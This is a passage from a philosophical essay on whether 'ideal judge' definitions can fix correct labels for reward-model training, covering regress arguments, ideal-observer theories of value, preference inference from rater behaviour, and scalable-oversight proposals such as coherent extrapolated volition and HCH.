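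An endless series need not be a fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* points out that every natural number has a successor, and few people have found this worrying. A regress is vicious if it gives us a reason to reject the theory that produces it. Nolan, in *What's Wrong with Infinite Regresses?*, argues that regresses can be vicious for several reasons, so a verdict on one of the three regresses in this section doesn't automatically apply to the others.

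### What makes it true that the judge would agree?

Suppose a statement is true if and only if ideal judges would accept it. Then "answer A gives the right figure" is true if and only if ideal judges would accept it. But "ideal judges would accept that answer A gives the right figure" is also a statement, so it is true if and only if ideal judges would accept that statement. If we write J(p) for "ideal judges would accept p", we get the series p, J(p), J(J(p)) and so on.

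Bertrand Russell came close to this problem in a 1908 essay on the American pragmatist William James, reprinted in *Philosophical Essays* (1910). He summarised James's view as the claim that a truth is anything it pays to believe. Russell argued that this definition is useful only if we can find out that a belief pays without already knowing anything James would call a truth. To find out whether it pays to believe in Roman Catholicism, we would need to know the consequences of believing it and of rejecting it, and which are better. Russell thought it far easier to settle whether popes have always been infallible. He didn't describe an endless series, but one follows if "it pays to believe this" is itself true only because it pays to believe that it pays.

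Russell noticed that James had a way to stop the regress. James took for granted the plain facts of the senses and simple truths such as "1 and 1 make 2", and applied his definition of truth only to everything else. Russell objected that this defined truth only for doubtful cases and relied on facts that the definition didn't explain.

The German logician Gottlob Frege argued in "The Thought" (1918) that every definition of truth fails. Suppose we define a true idea as one that corresponds to reality. To decide whether an idea is true, we would have to decide whether it is true that the idea corresponds to reality, and then "the game could begin again". Frege thought the same would happen with any other property used to define truth, and acceptance by ideal judges would be one such property.

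You could find out whether careful people with calculators would accept answer A by asking some of them, without using the word "true", so it isn't obvious that a regress has to follow. Kim (2021), in *Frege's Choice*, explains why this would not have satisfied Frege. Frege held that to judge anything is to acknowledge that a thought is true. If truth is a property, then acknowledging that a thought is true means judging that it has this property. That second judgement consists in acknowledging the truth of a second thought, and so on, so we could never say what judging consists in. On Kim's reading, Frege kept his account of judgement and concluded that truth is not a property.

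The philosopher Peter Hanks avoids the regress by rejecting Frege's account of judgement. In his view, to judge that 5 is prime is to apply the property of being prime to the number 5, so there is no thought whose truth we must then acknowledge. *Why Frege thought it to be "probable" that truth is indefinable* (2016) interprets Frege's argument as not involving a regress at all. On this reading, his point was that definitions of truth are circular in a way that prevents us from learning anything by applying them, which would make his complaint much like Russell's.

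### Equivalents and explanations

If £1,629 is the right figure, then it is true that £1,629 is the right figure, and true that this is true, and so on for ever. Nobody has to work through the series, because the growth of £1,000 at compound interest settles every member of it at once. Frege himself thought that "5 is a prime number" and "it is true that 5 is a prime number" express the same thought, so anyone who judges one has already judged the other. (Kim adds that Frege thought this could not be so if truth were a property.)

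The series of ideal judges can be just as harmless. If A is right, ideal judges would accept that it is, and if they understood their own situation well enough, they would also accept that they would accept it. As long as "if and only if" means only that each of these claims is true exactly when the others are, the sum can determine whether they are true.

The constitutive claim changes this by making each member of the series depend on the next. Answer A is right *because* ideal judges would accept it. It is true that they would accept it *because* they would accept that claim too, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares such a series to borrowing sugar. Anne gets a bag from Breanna, who borrowed it from Craig, who borrowed it from Devi. If the chain of borrowers never ends, Anne has gained a bag of sugar without anyone losing one, and we can't say where it came from.

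Some philosophers accept such chains. Ricki Bliss argues that each member has a good explanation in the next, and that the chain fails only if we use it to explain why anything has the property in question. But a theory of truth is meant to explain what it is for anything to be true, so this defence doesn't help it.

Graham Priest describes a chain of objects, each of which becomes active only if the next one makes it active. Either all of them are active or none are, and nothing in the chain determines which. Statements about the condolence drafts can form a similar chain. Suppose that "the plain draft is better" is true only because ideal judges would accept it, that this is true only because they would accept that they would accept it, and so on. These statements could all be true or all be false. We can construct the same series for the warm draft, and neither series gives us a reason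 to prefer one draft to the other. The content regress is therefore vicious for a general theory on which judges' acceptance makes statements true.

### Stopping after one step

If a definition of correctness covers only labels, the regress can stop almost at once. Suppose "the plain draft is better" is correct because the ideal judge would choose that draft. We can then ask what makes it true that she would choose it, and the answer can be her character and what she knows about the colleague. These are ordinary facts about a person, like her preference for tea over coffee, so the definition doesn't apply to them.

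James had the same reply available, and it requires the same concession that some things are true whether or not an ideal judge would accept them. The definition is therefore not an account of truth. The reply also raises the question of why the label isn't an ordinary fact too, as the growth of £1,000 surely is.

The definition also leads to a regress if the judge's verdict is itself a judgement about which draft is better. Suppose that "better" means "what the ideal judge would judge to be better". When she asks herself which draft is better, she is asking which one she would judge to be better. To answer that, she must ask which one she would judge that she would judge to be better, and so on, without ever reaching a question about the drafts themselves. The team can prevent this by defining the label through a response of hers that isn't a judgement about which draft is better. For example,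 the better draft could be the one that she would send, or the one that would comfort her if she were the colleague. The label would then be correct because of a choice or a feeling. That may be sensible to record, but many people who say that an ideal judge would know the better draft mean that she would recognise its merits.

### Who checks the expert?

A developer might test a reward model against gold labels, have an expert check the labels, and have a panel check the expert. Somebody could then ask who checked the panel. This regress concerns the evidence that a label is correct, not what makes it correct.

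The philosopher F. C. S. Schiller distinguished truth that someone merely claims from truth that has passed a test, and concluded that "truth" is ambiguous. In response, Russell imagined a grocer who points to some margarine and calls it butter. A customer who tests it and says it isn't butter means the same thing by "butter" as the grocer did, and one of them is wrong. Likewise, certified and uncertified labels are correct in the same sense, if they are correct at all, and certification only gives us a reason to trust a label.

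The ancient sceptics asked whether anyone could have such a reason. The Information Philosopher's *Infinite Regress* quotes Sextus Empiricus, who wrote that we remain in doubt about disputed things as long as "the criterion of truth" is not apparent. A criterion is a test for telling true beliefs from false ones, and people disagree about which test to use. Sextus argued elsewhere in the same work, *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, that settling this disagreement requires an agreed criterion, which we can't have until the disagreement is settled. Philosophers call this the problem of the criterion.

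Roderick Chisholm gave the problem of the criterion its best-known modern form in a 1973 lecture of the same name. He asked two questions: what do we know, and how can we tell whether we know something? The sceptic concludes that we can't answer either question, because we would first have to answer the other. Methodists, as Chisholm called them, start with a general test and use it to work out what they know, while particularists start with some things they are sure they know and look for a test that fits them.

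For labels, the two questions are which labels are right and which procedures produce right labels. A methodist might start by trusting whatever three qualified accountants agree on. A particularist would start with a few labels she is sure of, and trust the accountants only if they got those right. Chisholm, a particularist, objected that a methodist has no good reason to choose one broad test over another, but he admitted that his own approach also begs the question against the sceptic.

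Russell had already made a similar point against the pragmatists. If they retreated to saying that usefulness is only a sign of truth, he wrote, they would have to show that the two go together in known cases, which would require already knowing many truths. Likewise, nobody can show that an expert's approval is a sign of a correct label without already knowing, on other grounds, that some labels are correct.

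### Where the checking can stop

The Stanford Encyclopedia describes three general responses to a regress. Foundationalists stop at something that needs no support from another member of the series, coherentists let the members support each other, and infinitists accept that the series never ends.

A foundationalist team would stop the regress at labels that nobody has any reason to doubt, such as sums it can check by hand. These are a fairly good test of an expert, because easy and hard sums call for the same skill. Condolence letters have easy cases too, since a letter that offers sympathy for the wrong parent is clearly worse than one that names the right parent. But almost anybody would pass that test, so passing it gives us little reason to trust someone's preference for a warm draft over a plain one.

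Under coherentism, the team would compare the labels, the experts and the reward model with each other and make changes wherever they conflict. Russell raised an objection to Harold Joachim's view that truth itself consists in coherence. He pointed out that the false statement that Bishop Stubbs was hanged for murder could belong to a coherent set of false statements, as in a good novel. Similarly, if the team trained its reward model on the three raters who prefer £1,500 and promoted one of them to be its expert, the labels, the expert and the reward model would all agree on the wrong figure.

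Infinitism seems the least practical, but Jeanne Peijnenburg and David Atkinson have shown that an endless chain can still support a definite probability. Suppose that a gold label has a 95% chance of being right if the expert who set it is competent and a 60% chance if she isn't. If P is the probability that the label is right and Q is the probability that the expert is competent, then:

P = 0.95Q + 0.60(1 − Q) = 0.60 + 0.35Q

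If we know nothing about the expert, P could be anywhere from 60% to 95%. Suppose the same two figures connect her competence to that of the panel that checked her, and the panel's competence to that of whoever checked the panel. Then P must lie between about 88% and 93%, even if we know nothing about these last checkers. With an endless chain, P is 0.60/0.65, or about 92%. More distant checkers affect P less, so a team doesn't need to reach the end of the chain. But it does need the 95% and 60% figures, which it can't estimate without labels it already knows to be right.

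If nobody may rely on a check until someone has certified it, the regress is vicious and no label would ever pass, but we don't have to accept that demand. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes explanations in which a property is passed along a chain from those in which each link works by itself. Peter Klein, an infinitist, uses this distinction to argue that one belief can be a reason for another simply because it makes the other more probable. He thinks the first belief must also be justified, but that its justification isn't what makes it a reason. Similarly, a calculator's answer is good evidence because of how the calculator works, and it was equally good evidence before anybody tested the calculator. A team needs a further check when it has a specific reason for doubt, such as a cracked screen or two experts who disagree. This won't satisfy a sceptic who wants proof that the calculator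 works, but that demand applies to all knowledge, not just to labels.

The philosopher Hasok Chang adds that people can begin with a rough standard and use it to build a better one, which then corrects the first.

All of these responses assume that the expert can be wrong. Under scorer's discretion, the checking would stop with her, but the easy cases could no longer test her.

### Guidelines for reading the guidelines

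Suppose raters disagree about what "choose the more helpful reply" means, so the team adds a page explaining that a helpful reply gives the user what she wants. Raters then ask whether that means what she asked for or what she would be glad to have, and the team writes another page. OpenAI's contractors could ask such questions in a chat room, but the answers were also in words, which someone could have misunderstood.

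Ludwig Wittgenstein discussed this problem in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). If we always need an interpretation to know what a rule requires, we can make any action fit the rule by choosing a suitable interpretation, so the rule requires nothing in particular.

Saul Kripke developed the problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He imagines that you have never added numbers as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant a different function, "quus", which gives the same results as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. In that case you should have answered 5. All your past answers fit both functions, so the sceptic asks what fact about you makes it true that you meant plus.

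A rater could be in the same position. Suppose every interest question she has seen covered ten years or less. Her work fits both the ordinary rule for compound interest and a rule under which interest compounds for terms of up to ten years but is simple for longer ones. For £1,000 over eleven years at 5%, the first rule gives £1,710.34 and the second gives £1,550. She could point to the instruction to add each year's interest to the balance, but the sceptic would reply that "each year" may have meant each year of a term no longer than ten.

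Kripke rejects the answer that she meant the ordinary rule because she was disposed to say £1,710.34 if anyone asked. People's dispositions are limited, since some numbers are too long to read in a lifetime. People also have dispositions to make mistakes. Someone who regularly forgets to carry a digit is adding badly, not computing some other function correctly. Finally, what a person would say does not establish what the rule requires her to say.

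Kripke objects to the obvious repair, which is to consider the rater's dispositions under ideal conditions, with a perfect memory, unlimited time and no lapses of attention. He replies that we have no idea what people would say if their brains were large enough to handle every number. They might go mad, or start to follow something like quus. If we stipulate that the rater with the enlarged brain would carry out her original intention, she would certainly give the right answers, but we would be assuming that she intended one rule and not the other, which her dispositions were supposed to establish. This resembles the whatever-it-takes dilemma, except that the meaning of the question is now in doubt. In the interest example, we could choose good conditions for the judge because we knew what "compound" meant. Kripke argues that ideal dispositions can't explain how the word came to mean that.

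Jerry Fodor replied that scientists rely on idealisations without knowing everything that would happen if they were true. Nobody knows what the world would be like if molecules were perfectly elastic, yet the ideal gas law is still respectable. This is a fair answer to Kripke's remark about enlarged brains. It works less well against Paul Boghossian's argument in *The Rule-Following Considerations* (1989) about whether we can state the ideal conditions at all.

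Boghossian points out that what people believe about a thing depends on what else they believe. Someone may see a currawong, an Australian bird, in perfect light and call it a magpie because she thinks all the birds nearby are magpies. Ideal conditions would have to exclude every belief that could cause such a mistake, and there is no end to such beliefs. We could rule them all out by requiring that she have no misleading beliefs, but a misleading belief is one that leads her to apply the word wrongly, and we can't say which uses are wrong until we know what the word means. The physicist doesn't have this difficulty, because "perfectly elastic" can be defined without mentioning the law she wants to state.

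He also considers the proposal that people's best judgements determine what they mean. But those judgements must already have a meaning, or they wouldn't be judgements about anything. If ideal raters settle what a guideline requires by judging that it requires answer A, something else has to settle the meaning of that judgement. A team can accept this because it can explain one guideline in words its raters already understand, but that method can't explain how words come to mean anything.

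Kripke's solution, which he attributes to Wittgenstein, relies on the community. We say that someone means addition by "plus" if her answers agree with ours often enough. This describes when people accept that a speaker has grasped a rule, not what makes her answers correct. Kripke explicitly denies that the correct sum is by definition the one nearly everyone would give, so his solution does not support defining correct labels as the majority's labels.

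Wittgenstein concluded that "there is a way of grasping a rule which is not an interpretation". John McDowell argues in *Wittgenstein on Following a Rule* (1984) that Kripke overlooked the importance of this conclusion. The regress starts only if we suppose that understanding a rule always means interpreting it. People who have grown up with signposts go the way the arrow points without first choosing between possible meanings, because they have learned a practice in which going that way counts as following the sign and going the other way counts as a mistake. Similarly, a rater who has learned to calculate compound interest treats the eleventh year the same way as the tenth, and others who share the practice would correct her if she didn't.

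Critics complain that this doesn't explain what makes one way of going on correct. McDowell thinks that we shouldn't expect an explanation from outside the practice, and that wanting one leads us into the regress. Even if this view leaves something unexplained, it seems to describe correctly how people follow instructions, and it gives a team a sensible reason to stop writing more of them. Wittgenstein remarked that an explanation serves to prevent misunderstandings that would otherwise occur, not every misunderstanding we can imagine. For example, a guideline on compound interest doesn't need to rule out interest that stops compounding after ten years, because nobody would read it that way.

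The rule regress is vicious if every rule gets its meaning from an interpretation, but McDowell's reply gives us good reason to think that some rules don't. A shared practice stops the regress, though, and an ideal judge needs that practice as much as anyone does to understand what the team has asked her.

The practice may also leave some cases unsettled. Suppose the guideline for the condolence drafts is to choose the more tactful one. People in the colleague's community would all recognise some letters as tactless, and would correct a newcomer who didn't. But half might call the warm draft tactful and the other half intrusive, without either half thinking the other had misunderstood the word. If the team then wrote another page to settle the matter, it would be making a new rule, and raters who had chosen differently before would not have broken the old one.

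## Ideal observers and ratings of value

Many of the comparisons that train reward models require raters to judge which answer is better, and for pairs like the two condolence drafts there may be no independent fact for a rater to get right. An ideal-judge definition seems most useful here, because if nothing else makes one draft better, perhaps an ideal judge's preference does. Moral philosophers have worked on this idea for decades, and one of their main disagreements is whether someone who thinks that preferences make things good has any reason to require *ideal* preferences.

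### Two accounts of the judge

Roderick Firth's "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer" (1952) holds that to call an act right is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. Firth's ideal observer:

- knows every non-moral fact
- can imagine all of these facts vividly and at once
- has no stake in what happens to particular people or things
- feels no emotions towards particular individuals, such as jealousy or self-love
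- is consistent
- is otherwise like a normal human being

Firth leaves moral facts off the list because an observer who already knew what was right would make the definition circular. For the same reason, the observer's reaction has to be a felt experience and not a moral belief. Firth arrived at the list by considering how people assess moral judgements. For example, we discount a judge who didn't know the facts or who was related to one of the parties.

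An ideal observer of the condolence drafts would know how close the colleague was to her father and could picture her reading each draft. It is less clear that the observer should have no feelings for particular people, since grief is such a feeling. Richard Brandt objected in 1955 that two observers could meet all of Firth's conditions and still react differently. If they did, neither draft would be better, because the definition requires that any ideal observer would react the same way.

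David Lewis asks for less in "Dispositional Theories of Value" (1989). He proposes that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. For Lewis, to value a thing is to want to want it, so a smoker who wishes she didn't crave cigarettes doesn't value them. Conditions are ideal when we have the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing. Sobel (2009) notes in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that this requires a completely accurate imagination but not knowledge of every truth. Lewis doesn't require impartiality either. His judges are "we", and he allows that people unlike us might value other things. A rater from the colleague's own community could therefore be a good judge for Lewis, while Firth would first want her to give up her attachment to that community.

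### Why improve the judge?

You can make your watch a better guide to the time by charging the battery or having the mechanism cleaned. This makes sense because the time doesn't depend on your watch. Enoch (2005) points out in *Why idealize?* that if the watch's reading determined the time, whatever it showed would be right, and you would have no such reason to charge the battery.

The same reasoning applies to raters. It makes sense to give a rater a calculator for the compound-interest question because £1,629 is the right answer whatever she chooses. But suppose preferences make one condolence draft better than another. The five raters already have preferences, and it isn't obvious why we should care what they would prefer after more sleep and reading. In terms of the Euthyphro contrast, people can give the usual reason for improving a judge only if they think she tracks the value, not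 if they think her response constitutes it.

Enoch concludes that theories that base value on people's responses face a dilemma. If they use people's actual desires, they give implausible results, because people often want things that turn out badly for them. Idealised desires give more plausible results, but adding conditions merely to get the results we want is ad hoc. An idealiser might reply that we do trust desires more when people form them with good information. Enoch answers that we do so because we assume, rightly or wrongly, that values are independent of us and that information helps us detect them.

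He accepts that idealisers are in a better position if they argue that our ordinary idea of value is partly mistaken and propose a replacement that keeps what is useful in it. Sobel observes that Lewis, Railton and several others offered their theories in this spirit, so this is a large concession. The concession also helps a labelling team that openly stipulates what "better" will mean in its dataset, though the team would still need a practical reason for choosing one set of conditions over another.

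### Wanting the thing as it is

Sobel defends idealisation in theories of what is good for a person. He imagines a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible. In a sense, she wants only the marriage she falsely imagines, not the one she would have. For Sobel, the point of giving people information is to make their desires respond to what the options are like.

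He compares this to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The tester might vary the order of the flavours, have her clean her palate between samples and make sure she is equally hungry each time. The tester can design this test without knowing which flavour will win and without assuming that any flavour is best independently of her liking it. The procedure helps her grasp a fact about what each flavour tastes like to her.

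This gives a team one good reason to improve its raters' conditions even for questions of value. Suppose a rater skims the condolence drafts and prefers the warm one because she thinks it contains the offer to take over some work, when that offer is in the plain one. The team can ask her to reread them without assuming that either draft is better.

Enoch had also argued that theories like Sobel's should start from actual desires, since their appeal lies in connecting a person's good with the person as she is. Sobel replies that informed desires needn't be alien to us. Visitors to a town ask local people which restaurants are good, without worrying that the preferences they form from the answers will not be their own.

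Enoch did not think this settled the matter. In his reply, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, he again points out that these philosophers usually privilege some of our actual responses rather than letting all of them determine the facts. His request for a reason to do so seems fair, and it applies to each condition separately. Sobel's rationale supports giving a judge accurate information about the options, but it gives little support to Firth's requirement that she have no attachments, because you can know exactly what a letter is like and still care more about one reader than another.

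Sobel himself had argued in 1994 that even accurate information has limits. Nobody could know from experience what each of her possible first kisses would be like, because she can have only one. Similarly, the colleague can't read both drafts as the first message she receives after her father's death.

### Taking the shirt to the window

Jurjako (2024), in *Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*, answers Enoch by comparing reasons with colours. Suppose that to be red is to look red to normal people in normal light. Colour then depends on people's responses, but some conditions are still better than others for judging it. For example, a navy shirt may look black under a shop's lamps, so a shopper has good reason to take it to the window. Jurjako also thinks that when we ordinarily talk about reasons, we assume only that we can be wrong about them, not that they are independent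 of us. On his view, a theory based on idealised responses can explain how we can be wrong.

Jaffro, in *Are moral reasons response-dependent?*, objects to a similar comparison by the philosopher Michael Smith. Jaffro argues that when we see a colour, we respond to an object's disposition to produce that experience in us, whereas a responsible person appreciates reasons in the light of many moral considerations. Seeing that a shirt is navy requires no weighing, but a rater choosing between the condolence drafts may have to weigh warmth, brevity and an offer of practical help against one another.

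The colour comparison still shows that it can be reasonable to prefer some responses to others even when responses constitute the property. But the comparison works partly because people already agree that daylight is a good standard for judging the colour of shirts, and they mostly see the same colours in it. Nobody has established comparable conditions for judging condolence letters.

In *Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View* (2026), Jurjako defends the view that a fact is a reason for someone to do something if and only if she would be disposed to do it on the basis of that fact when she is rational. By "rational" he means little more than choosing suitable means to one's ends, and he leaves people to refine and negotiate the details. He does not assume that all rational people would agree. This seems a sensible view of reasons, but it doesn't give a team grounds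 to expect a single correct label for the drafts either.

The philosopher Dale Dorsey argues that critics and defenders of idealisation have both overlooked how many roles it can play. This fairly describes the exchange between Enoch and Sobel. We can correct a rater's false beliefs about the drafts without assuming that one draft is better. But we need a further reason to want her to be calmer, more impartial or more reflective as well, and neither Sobel's argument nor the comparison with colour provides one.

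### More information or longer reflection

Suppose one of the five raters has read both condolence drafts carefully and can't decide between them. There are at least two reasonable ways to improve her conditions.

The team could give her more information. She spends a week reading what bereaved people have written about the letters they received, and talks to some of them. Many remember how few people dared to mention the person who had died. She decides the warm draft is better.

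Or the team could give her a month to think but no new information. She realises that she liked the warm draft partly for the quality of its writing. She considers what a letter between colleagues is for, and concludes that it should require as little as possible of its reader. She decides that the plain draft is better.

Unlike the reflective rater, the informed rater has learned what it is like to receive such letters. Sobel's argument would support siding with the informed rater if a letter's value depended only on what it is like to receive. But we might also judge a letter by whether it is sincere and suits the relationship. After a week with bereaved people, the informed rater may be too moved to notice that the warm draft claims a closeness that the two colleagues don't have.

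To choose between the informed verdict and the reflective one, we have to decide whether being moved or having some distance better helps a person see what matters in a condolence letter. Both views are opinions about what makes such a letter good, which is the question the ideal judge was supposed to answer.

The team could give the rater both the week of reading and the month of thought, but it would have to choose an order. If she reads first, she will reflect with the bereaved people's stories in mind, but if she reflects first, she may read the same stories as further proof that grieving people already have too much to cope with.

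Averaging doesn't avoid the choice either. Suppose that 80% of informed raters choose the warm draft, but only 30% of reflective raters do. If w is the share of the weight that the team gives to informed raters, the combined support for the warm draft is:

0.8w + 0.3(1 − w) = 0.3 + 0.5w

This is more than half if w is greater than 0.4, so the warm draft wins with equal weights and loses if the reflective raters count twice as much. The team has to decide how much each kind of judge should count, even if it chooses equal weights.

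### Three worries about idealised values

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines this problem in his essay *On the limits of idealized values* (2021). He had been inclined to accept that what is valuable for you is whatever an idealised version of you would value, but came to worry about indeterminacy, circularity and passivity in this view.

The condolence example illustrates indeterminacy, where different ways of idealising a person may produce different values and nothing determines which are really hers. Carlsmith gives a more extreme case, in which a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy prefers a world of intricate light patterns, which it can't explain to him, to a world of happy puppies. This galaxy-sized self might have discovered something precious, or it might just have lost touch with everything he cares about. If its preferences define what is valuable for him,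 we can't use what is valuable for him to decide which has happened.

Carlsmith accepts that some indeterminacy may be harmless. His possible selves might disagree about a great deal but all agree that he shouldn't devote his life to eating bricks. Similarly, the informed and reflective raters would both reject a condolence letter that named the wrong parent. A team could therefore keep the labels on which all reasonable idealisations agree and treat the other pairs as having no correct label. It would still have to decide which idealisations were reasonable, but it could often do so without settling the hardest cases.

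Asking the rater herself to choose between more information and longer reflection raises the worry about circularity. We could go by her actual opinion, much as Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea of coherent extrapolated volition appeals partly to the person you wish you were. But she may be undecided about this too. And if she has an opinion, we would be treating it as infallible while allowing that all her other opinions about value might be wrong.

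We could instead ask what she would choose if she were idealised, but then we need to know which idealisation to use. Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that can't agree on a voting procedure to vote on it using the best procedure. Requiring the idealised rater to approve of the process that produced her doesn't help, because the informed rater may approve of her week of reading and the reflective rater of her month of thought. Carlsmith points out that someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips could also approve of the brainwashing. So circularity can return even when we describe each set of conditions without words like "correct" or "better", because we still have to choose between them.

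Passivity is a problem for the ideal judge herself. Carlsmith imagines someone who believes that she should do whatever she would do with full information, and who then gets full information. She still has to decide what to do, and if she tries to predict her choice instead of making it, she will never choose. So if a team defines the better draft as the one the judge would send, the judge can't use that definition to decide which draft to send. Carlsmith adds that passivity is less of a problem for theories based on attitudes that simply arise in us, such as desires.

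Carlsmith concludes that at some point a person has to choose without trying to match what a better version of herself would choose. He still finds it useful to imagine such versions, but as advisers he can follow or ignore. A team could treat its informed and reflective raters the same way. It would learn from each, but it could not claim that either had found the correct label, and it would have to defend its own choice between them.

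### Telling preferences from errors

Most teams have plenty of ratings but no idealised raters to consult. They cannot identify the raters' mistakes from the ratings alone, or work out what the raters would have chosen without those mistakes. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in "Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (2018) that this requires further assumptions.

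They describe a person's behaviour as the product of two things. Her reward function, R, represents how much she wants each outcome. Her planner, p, is whatever turns these wants into actions, including all her biases and slips. Together they produce her policy, π, which specifies what she would do in every situation:

p(R) = π

An observer can learn about π by watching her, but has to infer p and R. Suppose that a rater always prefers fluent answers, and so chooses £1,500 over £1,629. At least three explanations fit:

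- She wants accurate answers, but fluent writing misleads her.
- She wants fluent answers and chooses them without error.
- She wants answers that aren't fluent, but always chooses the opposite of what she wants.

More observations of her choices won't help, because for any reward function there is some planner that would turn it into the same behaviour.

The last explanation seems far too complicated, so we might hope to rule it out by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it.

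1. If you have a program for p and R, you can produce π by applying p to R. The program for the pair therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program for π.
2. If you have a program for π, you need only a few more lines to describe a person who wants to do exactly what π specifies and always does what she wants.
3. The explanation on which she never makes a mistake is therefore almost as simple as any explanation can be.

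The same is true if she wants the opposite of everything she does, and always acts against her wants. An explanation with ordinary human wants and biases is probably longer, because it has to specify which of her actions are mistakes. Even if it were the shortest, reversing both her wants and the way she acts on them would give an explanation almost as short.

One possible reply is that "a few more lines" depends on the programming language. We could design a language in which ordinary human motives were much easier to describe than strange ones. But we would then be relying on what we already believe about human motives, not on simplicity alone.

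Even if we ask the rater whether she made a mistake, her answer is more behaviour that we have to interpret. If she says "I should have checked the sum", we take this as better evidence of what she wants than her original choice. We are probably right, but we are assuming that people's calm second thoughts reveal their wants better than their hurried first choices do. People make assumptions like this about each other all the time. Armstrong and Mindermann's result shows that we can't derive these assumptions from behaviour, but it doesn't show that they are mistaken.

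A team that takes Bradley–Terry scores to measure what raters want makes an assumption of this kind, namely that raters are more likely to choose the reply they value more. Under that assumption, the three-to-two split gives £1,500 a lead of 0.41. If we assumed instead that raters tend to choose the reply they value less, the same five choices would give £1,629 that lead. Nobody would adopt the second assumption for raters in general, but it ranks the replies correctly when a fluent answer misleads people who want an accurate one.

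A team can still find out what raters would choose under conditions it specifies. It can give some of them a calculator and an hour, or a week of reading about bereavement, and record their answers. It could then train a model to predict such answers for other items. But it can't subtract the errors from its existing ratings without first deciding what counts as an error. In the interest example, arithmetic determines which answers are errors. For the condolence drafts, the team would have to decide whether a week among bereaved people removes a rater's bias or introduces one, and more records of her choices can't settle that.

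## Ideal judges in proposals for supervising AI

When a rater gets a compound-interest sum wrong, somebody else can redo it and correct her. This stops working if an AI system knows more than anyone who could check it. Researchers call the problem of supervising such a system scalable oversight, and several of their proposals rely on a judge who is better placed than any real one. In some proposals the system should aim at the judge's verdict, while in others the judge is an ordinary person whose verdict, researchers argue, would usually be correct with the right help.

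### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes a goal for an AI far more intelligent than people. It begins with a man named Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Fred has decided on A, but in another sense he wants B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in this second sense his volition.

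Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies the same idea to all of humankind, which is J in the ideal-judge schema. C is the situation we would be in "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. The AI would act on the wishes people would share in that situation. A simple majority would not be enough, since the strong, settled preference of 10% of people might outweigh a weak and confused preference of 60%. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to require more agreement to bring something about than to prevent it. For example, if our distant future selves would probably prize cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, that might justify protecting today's cheesecakes, but not filling everyone's life with them.

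It is unclear whether this verdict defines the right answer. In 2004, Yudkowsky called CEV an "initial dynamic", a way of asking people what they want an advanced AI to do, and they might answer that CEV should be replaced. On this description, CEV is a procedure that could go wrong. But he also wrote that all he could do was take the reply he would give under such conditions "and call it the right answer".

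Arbital is an online reference work to which Yudkowsky contributed. Its article *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* makes the constitutive claim that what is right for a person at a given moment is whatever would result from extrapolating her mind as it is at that moment. Nobody can run the extrapolation, so any answer that a person or an AI gives is only an estimate of the result.

The words "at that moment" mean that killing would not become right if you took a pill that made you want to kill people, because "right" would still refer to the result for your mind before the pill. This complicates the test of changing the judges and seeing whether the correct label changes. On Arbital's account the label stays the same, which normally suggests that it doesn't depend on the judges, yet it depends entirely on the judges as they were before the change. Comparing two people with different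 minds is a better test, because Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* allows that their extrapolated wishes may conflict.

The conditions also bring back the risk of circularity. Arbital's account of CEV concedes that even "know more" seems to be a value-laden term. Some "arguments", such as a rotating pattern of pixels, might change a person's mind by manipulating her brain. The extrapolation has to exclude these and keep the valid arguments, and Arbital proposes telling them apart by whatever conditions we would endorse for doing so. Without an independent account of which endorsements count, this comes close to requiring whatever it takes to be right.

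Yudkowsky replies that programmers have to start somewhere, and that they could begin with a satisfactory version of the process and use it to work out a better one. He admits that different starting versions might lead to different final ones, which is the indeterminacy that troubled Carlsmith, but he is prepared to accept any of them that would give us a nice place to live. This is a reasonable attitude for an engineer, but it judges the results by something other than the process that was supposed to define what is right.

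Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", a broad-minded person who would look at the outcome of extrapolating what humanity wants and approve or veto it. He worries that she might veto moral progress, since many Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000. If extrapolation defines what is right, she can only check whether the programmers ran it properly, because vetoing the result as terrible would mean judging it by some other standard.

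Arbital's advice for cases where people's extrapolated wishes conflict is easier to apply. The AI should prevent what nearly everyone would want it to prevent and otherwise leave people alone. For example, it would stop a machine from turning people into paperclips but would not choose their pizza toppings. It would presumably also let the user choose between the condolence drafts. If the wishes agreed on nothing, Arbital advises suspecting that the programmers had chosen a silly way to extrapolate them. But it warns that a team that kept changing the method until the results looked sensible would probably end up with a version whose remaining flaws were hidden. Arbital also advises against using CEV for anyone's first advanced AI, because the goal is so complicated and open-ended, and the AI would have to pursue it on its own.

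In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic uses words like "good" and "ethical" in their ordinary senses rather than defining them through an idealised judge. It leaves open what makes ethical claims true. Anthropic hopes that Claude will endorse the constitution's values on reflection, but doesn't claim that this endorsement would make them right.

### A person who consults copies of himself

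In *Humans Consulting HCH*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (paulfchristiano, 2018) wanted to describe a person's "enlightened judgment" precisely. He imagined a man named Hugh who can ask a machine questions. The machine answers exactly as Hugh would if Hugh had the machine, so Hugh is in effect consulting a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano called this process HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH".

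Suppose that Hugh can add 5% to a number but has no patience for long sums. To find out what £1,000 becomes after ten years, he asks the machine's copy of him for the balance after nine. That copy asks another for the balance after eight, and so on until a copy needs only the starting balance of £1,000. Each copy adds 5% once and passes the result back up the chain. Hugh receives the nine-year balance, £1,551.33, adds 5%, and gets £1,628.89.

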